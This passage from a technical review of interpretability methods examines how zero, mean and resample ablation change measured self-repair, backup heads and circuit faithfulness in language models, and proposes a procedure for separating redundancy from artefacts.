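They gradually moved the internal state at the final position from its value on the clean text towards its value on the damaged text, and compared the resulting logit with a straight-line prediction. The prediction worked well for the first quarter of the way, whether or not the model eventually recovered. Over the full distance, the error was roughly four to eight times larger when the model did not recover than when it did, depending on the model and layer.

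Successful recovery therefore coincided with a nearly linear response. That is compatible with compensation being a routine part of the computation. But cases where the model failed may also have involved larger changes to its internal state, which would leave the nearly linear region sooner, so the comparison doesn't establish that nonlinearity caused the failures.

### Standing opposition or dormant backups?

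Ahmad and colleagues describe self-repair as the release of opposition that was present before the ablation. Their data support a somewhat weaker description, because a unit can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer in the clean run. According to its fitted line, one attention direction in Mistral raised the preference for the right answer by 0.22 in the clean run and by 0.39 with the core at its opposite value. They count this direction as a counterweight, but it could equally be called a backup that is already partly active.

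Conversely, a unit can score as opposing the answer while writing nothing on the clean input. In the bent example, the later unit adds 0 on the clean input and 1 on the partner, so its measured contribution is −1. The negative score means only that the unit helps more on the partner than on the clean input.

The backup heads as a group seem to be partly active before ablation. They already supported the right name before Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers, so the growth in their support cannot come only from the removal of suppression. Other heads do work against the right name in the intact model, such as the name-suppressing heads that Gupta and colleagues studied in GPT-2 XL.

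The strongest evidence for a dormant backup comes from a head in GPT-2 small's eleventh layer that Gong and colleagues examined individually. In the intact model, the head directly contributed only 0.07 to the difference between the names, although at the final position it already gave 29% of its attention to the correct name. After they removed the name movers, its contribution rose to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero.

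Ahmad and colleagues tested the same head and found a slope of −0.012, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Moving two name movers from their clean outputs to the opposite-name outputs would raise the head's contribution by only about 0.02. This could mean that the head responds mainly outside the natural range, as a dormant backup would. But the experiments also differed in that Gong and colleagues removed three name movers instead of two and measured only the head's direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues also found slopes reliably different from zero for all ten heads, including this one, when they used another reference value.

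They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no slope in the clean model and activates only under ablation. Their experiments would be poor at finding one, because they chose the units in the true-or-false task by vocabulary and estimated slopes between natural values. A researcher could look for one by moving the name movers gradually from their clean outputs to another sentence's outputs, and separately to zero, while tracking each later head's contribution. A dormant backup's contribution would stay flat across the outputs the name movers produce on real text and rise only beyond that range. Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down to zero but reported the backups' response only as a group. Ahmad and colleagues tracked individual heads but moved the name movers only towards, and past, the opposite name.

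## Do judgements of redundancy and importance change with the ablation?

Most researchers who ablate a component do so to decide whether the model needs it for a task, whether another component does the same job, or whether it does nothing, rather than to measure self-repair. Their conclusion can stay the same even when the measured effect changes a lot, but if that effect was close to zero, a small change can be enough to alter the conclusion.

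### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

In May 2026, an independent researcher looked for the attention head responsible for one feature of Gemma-2-2B. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream after layer 12, and it was active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. The researcher ran the model on 2,000 artificial sequences in which token A is followed by B, and A then appears again. Ablating the heads of layer 12 one at a time changed the feature's activation as follows.

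| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 looks like the feature's main source. Under mean ablation, none of these heads lowers the feature at all.

The researcher blamed the zeros, since the model was never trained with a head that outputs zeros. But the averages came from the same 2,000 sequences, which all contain a repetition, so mean ablation would preserve any signal from head 3 that something has repeated. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with three different names.

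Resampling from text without repetitions could help decide between the two explanations, because it would replace the signal with values that the head really produces. The researcher did not resample, and tested only one layer of one model. The verdict also did not flip in every case, since removing head 6 reduced another feature by about 30% under both ablations. Only one MLP layer lies between these heads and the features, so the reversal is evidence more about the choice of replacement than about repair by later layers.

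### Circuit faithfulness

Researchers had already encountered this problem when testing circuits, the small sets of components thought to perform a task. A circuit's faithfulness is the percentage of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their IOI circuit, using mean ablation.

In 2024, Miller and colleagues remeasured the same circuit using other reasonable ways of ablating. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole outputs. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. The test that best matched this description gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the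 full model did. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores again.

The circuit's score also depended on whether averaging over prompts came before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 logits on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, and the circuit alone prefers it by 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Percentages of repaired loss have the same weakness.

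The ablation method also affected how well automatic circuit-finding tools seemed to work. Earlier researchers had tested three of these tools on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and all three appeared to miss part of the reference circuit. The tools relied on resampling, but the reference circuit included connections that matter only under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuit as the connections that matter under resampling, adapted all three tools to work on connections, and found that each recovered the circuit perfectly.

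### Noise and swapped prompts

A year earlier, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) had found similar disagreements between two ways of damaging a prompt. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on a damaged prompt, restored one component's activation from the intact prompt, and counted the component as important if the right answer returned. They damaged prompts either by adding random noise to the vectors for the key words or by replacing those words, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

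Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Earlier work with noise had found a clear peak in the early-middle layers and taken it as evidence that the model recalls facts there. They found that the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words, and that it hardly stood out with swapped words.

In the IOI task, adding noise and swapping words both picked out heads from the known circuit, but not the same ones. With noise, one early head that normally helps the model detect the repeated name appeared to harm performance. On intact prompts, this head attends from the second occurrence of the name to the first, and noise largely removed that pattern. Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model off its distribution, though they did not call the noise results illusory. They recommended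 swapping words because it still produces an ordinary prompt. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper peak.

### Verdicts that stayed the same

The largest comparison of zero and mean ablation, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found little disagreement between them. It covers six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, used gradients to estimate which parts matter on each example. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples.

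To test whether a task needs its circuit, the researchers ablated the circuit and, separately, a random set of other parts with the same number of heads and MLP layers. They then calculated

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

For example, if a model's accuracy is normally 100% but falls to 80% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.6. They also calculated a specificity gap, which is how many more percentage points of accuracy the model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is ablated than when another task's is.

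| Circuit made of | Method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Zero and mean ablation support the same conclusions. Removing a task's circuit of heads and MLP layers lowers accuracy, but removing another task's circuit lowers it nearly as much. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP layers and at least 0.80 for neurons. The largest disagreement was in the RelP neuron circuits of two Llama models, where necessity was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation but 0.39 and 0.36 under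 mean ablation.

This stability is compatible with the Gemma result, because the study's design makes its verdict hard to change. The researchers ablated the circuit and the random set in the same way, so some of the damage from strange values cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Accuracy is also less sensitive to small shifts than a feature's activation, since it changes only when the model's top answer does. The study removed many parts at once, did not try resampling and did not measure direct effects, so it cannot show whether the two ablations cause the same compensation.

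#### Replacing weights instead of activations

A second check tests something different, though its result looks reassuring. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set random fractions of a model's weights to zero and classified the resulting language errors. To test whether the choice of zero mattered, they repeated part of the experiment in Gemma-3-1B, replacing the weights with averages instead.

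Replacing weights with the average of the whole weight matrix changed the model's next-token predictions by an amount that typically differed by only about 2% from the change caused by zeros. The typical difference was about 17% for row averages and about 55% for column averages. Row and column averages also matched the results for zeros less closely when comparing damage to attention with damage to MLP layers.

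Roll and colleagues unsurprisingly got closely matching results from zeroing the weights and from replacing them with the whole-matrix average, because the replacement values were almost zero, at only about 0.2% of the size of the original weights.

Replacing weights with their average also does not produce the average activation. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, and its three inputs average 10, 2 and 1. Its average output is 3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 2.6, which is the value mean ablation would insert. But the three weights average zero, so replacing each with the average gives an output of 0 on every input. Zeroing weights does not always zero a component's output. A head whose key matrix is all zeros attends equally to every available position and still writes to the residual stream.

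*Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes replacing activations, which locates where information takes effect while the model runs, from replacing weights, which gives evidence about which parameters that information comes from. Agreement between the results of zeroing and averaging weights is therefore not evidence that zero and mean ablation of activations agree.

### Why redundancy depends on the replacement

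A component's measured importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing, so removing a component and restoring it can give different verdicts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two experiments on a pair of prompts:

- Noising runs the model on the original prompt and inserts a component's output from the altered prompt. This is resample ablation with a matched donor, and it tests whether the original output is necessary.
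- Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt and inserts the component's output from the original prompt. It tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, removing one has no effect, but restoring one when both are missing brings the answer back. If the model needs both, it loses the answer when either is removed, and restoring only one doesn't help. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as the first case.

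Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two results differ by exactly the interaction term introduced earlier:

effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, restoring one name mover head raised the difference between the two names' logits by 2.575, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.294. The interaction, which is the removal effect minus the restoration effect, was −2.281. The head ranks first among the model's 144 heads by restoration and twelfth by removal. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by restoration and between 15th and 128th by removal.

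Restoration misses heads that help detect a repeated name. The altered prompts contain three different names, so there is no repetition to detect. Restoring the output of one such head has almost no effect, because the other heads it works with are still processing the altered prompt. Restoration would also miss a backup head that is fully dormant in the clean run, because the restored output comes from that run.

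#### The choice of donor changes the ranking

The interaction tends to grow as the replacement moves away from the original output, so the disagreement depends on the donor. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by removal and by restoration. On the same task, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 when the donor sentence had the two names' roles swapped and 0.509 when it had three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three-name donors was only 0.15.

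Closer donors are not always better. A donor with swapped names also contains a repeated name, so the replacement keeps the information that a repetition occurred. Ranking heads by removal then puts none of the four induction heads in the top 26, although one ranks second with three-name donors. The interaction is small partly because swapped-name donors do not disturb the mechanism that these heads belong to.

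Mean ablation does not allow this comparison. No input produces the average output, so researchers have no donor run in which to restore the original output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore used individual three-name prompts instead of the averages that Wang and colleagues had used.

#### Removing two components together

Researchers also test for redundancy by removing two components together and comparing the joint loss with the two separate losses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference a cross-interaction:

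cross-interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B.

This quantity depends on the replacement too. Suppose two heads always output the same number, 1 on three quarters of inputs and −1 on the rest. They affect the logit only through a later unit, which adds their sum, capped at 1, to the logit. The table shows the losses on an input where both heads output 1.

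| Replacement | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (mean) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (zero) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 (resample, opposite donor) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The two heads look useless under mean ablation, like perfect substitutes under zero ablation, and individually important under resample ablation with an opposite donor. The later unit follows the same rule in all three cases, and nothing in this network switches on to compensate.

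In GPT-2 small, the cross-interactions vary among the documented backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues resampled the name movers from three-name prompts and measured how much the effect of removing each backup changed. For three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, it changed by no more than 0.02. For another documented backup, the loss from removing it rose from 0.05 to 0.31. A further one hurt performance in the intact model but helped once the name movers were resampled, with its effect moving from −0.36 to +0.24.

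Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups' direct contribution roughly tripled after zero ablation of the name movers. The two results are not directly comparable, because this one measures the group's direct effect and the other measures each head's total effect. But they show that whether a head counts as a backup can depend on the experiment.

Whether a large group of heads helps or hurts can depend on which other heads the researcher has resampled. Resampling the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the difference between the names by 4.75, while resampling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Resampling the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been resampled.

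### How to tell redundancy, compensation and artefacts apart

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend replacing activations with ones from altered prompts rather than with zeros or averages, because this lets the researcher change one property and hold the others fixed. They suggest small changes to the prompt when exploring, and a wide range of prompts when confirming that a circuit is complete. They add that backups usually compensate only partly. If later components restore 70% of what a head contributed, the remaining 30% is often still visible.

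Path patching, like the path cut in the Pythia experiments, changes the input to selected later components only. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to separate two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the answer only through component B. In the other, A affects the answer directly, while B receives A's output and amplifies or cancels it. Erasure is an example of the second.

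Combining this advice with the controls from earlier sections gives the following procedure.

1. **Define the ablation.** State what information the replacement should remove, where the donors or averages come from, which token positions change, and whether components ablated together share a donor. Check that the reference set does not preserve the information under study.
2. **Compare replacements on the same prompts.** Use zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from many donors, including both matched and unrelated text. For each, record the change in the logit, the change in the ablated component's direct effect, and the change in every later component's direct effect. Calculate the part due to the final normalisation separately.
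3. **Look at each later component in both runs.** This separates backups from erasure and reveals opposite changes that a total would hide.
4. **Block the response.** Ablate the original component again while holding the responding components at their clean outputs. If their response protects the answer, the damage should increase. Then use path patching to find out whether they respond to the ablated component directly or through something in between.
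5. **Repeat with control ablations.** Remove unrelated components that change the residual stream by a similar amount, not merely ones that do similar final damage.
6. **Vary the replacement in steps.** Move from the clean output towards several donor outputs, and separately towards zero. Check whether the response begins within the component's natural range and whether the responding components stay within theirs.

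The results then point to different explanations.

| Explanation | What later components do after the ablation | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passive redundancy | Those supplying the same signal keep their outputs unchanged | Removing two suppliers together costs more than the two separate losses combined, if a later unit had levelled off |
| Backup | One that contributed little contributes more | Blocking the increase adds damage, including with resampled outputs |
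| Erasure | One that lowered the logit lowers it less | Its opposition also rises and falls with the first component's output on ordinary text |
| Final normalisation | All direct contributions change by the same factor | The repair disappears when the researcher freezes that factor |
| Artefact | Some respond only to unnatural replacements, or leave their normal range | Unrelated changes of similar size provoke the same response |

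Evidence for an artefact needs the most care, because a response that appears only with zeros could still come from a real backup, as in the dropout example. Even then, counting it as part of how the model normally works would be misleading. A response to resampled outputs could still come from an unnatural combination of activations, but this is less likely if the same later components respond to several kinds of donor.

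A paper that follows this procedure should report the logits lost and the logits restored separately for each replacement, with the spread across prompts and donors. Without these, a figure such as "60% repaired" is hard to interpret, because it could mean that later components restored 0.6 of 1 logit or 0.006 of 0.01 logits. In the second case, a slightly different donor could change the conclusion.
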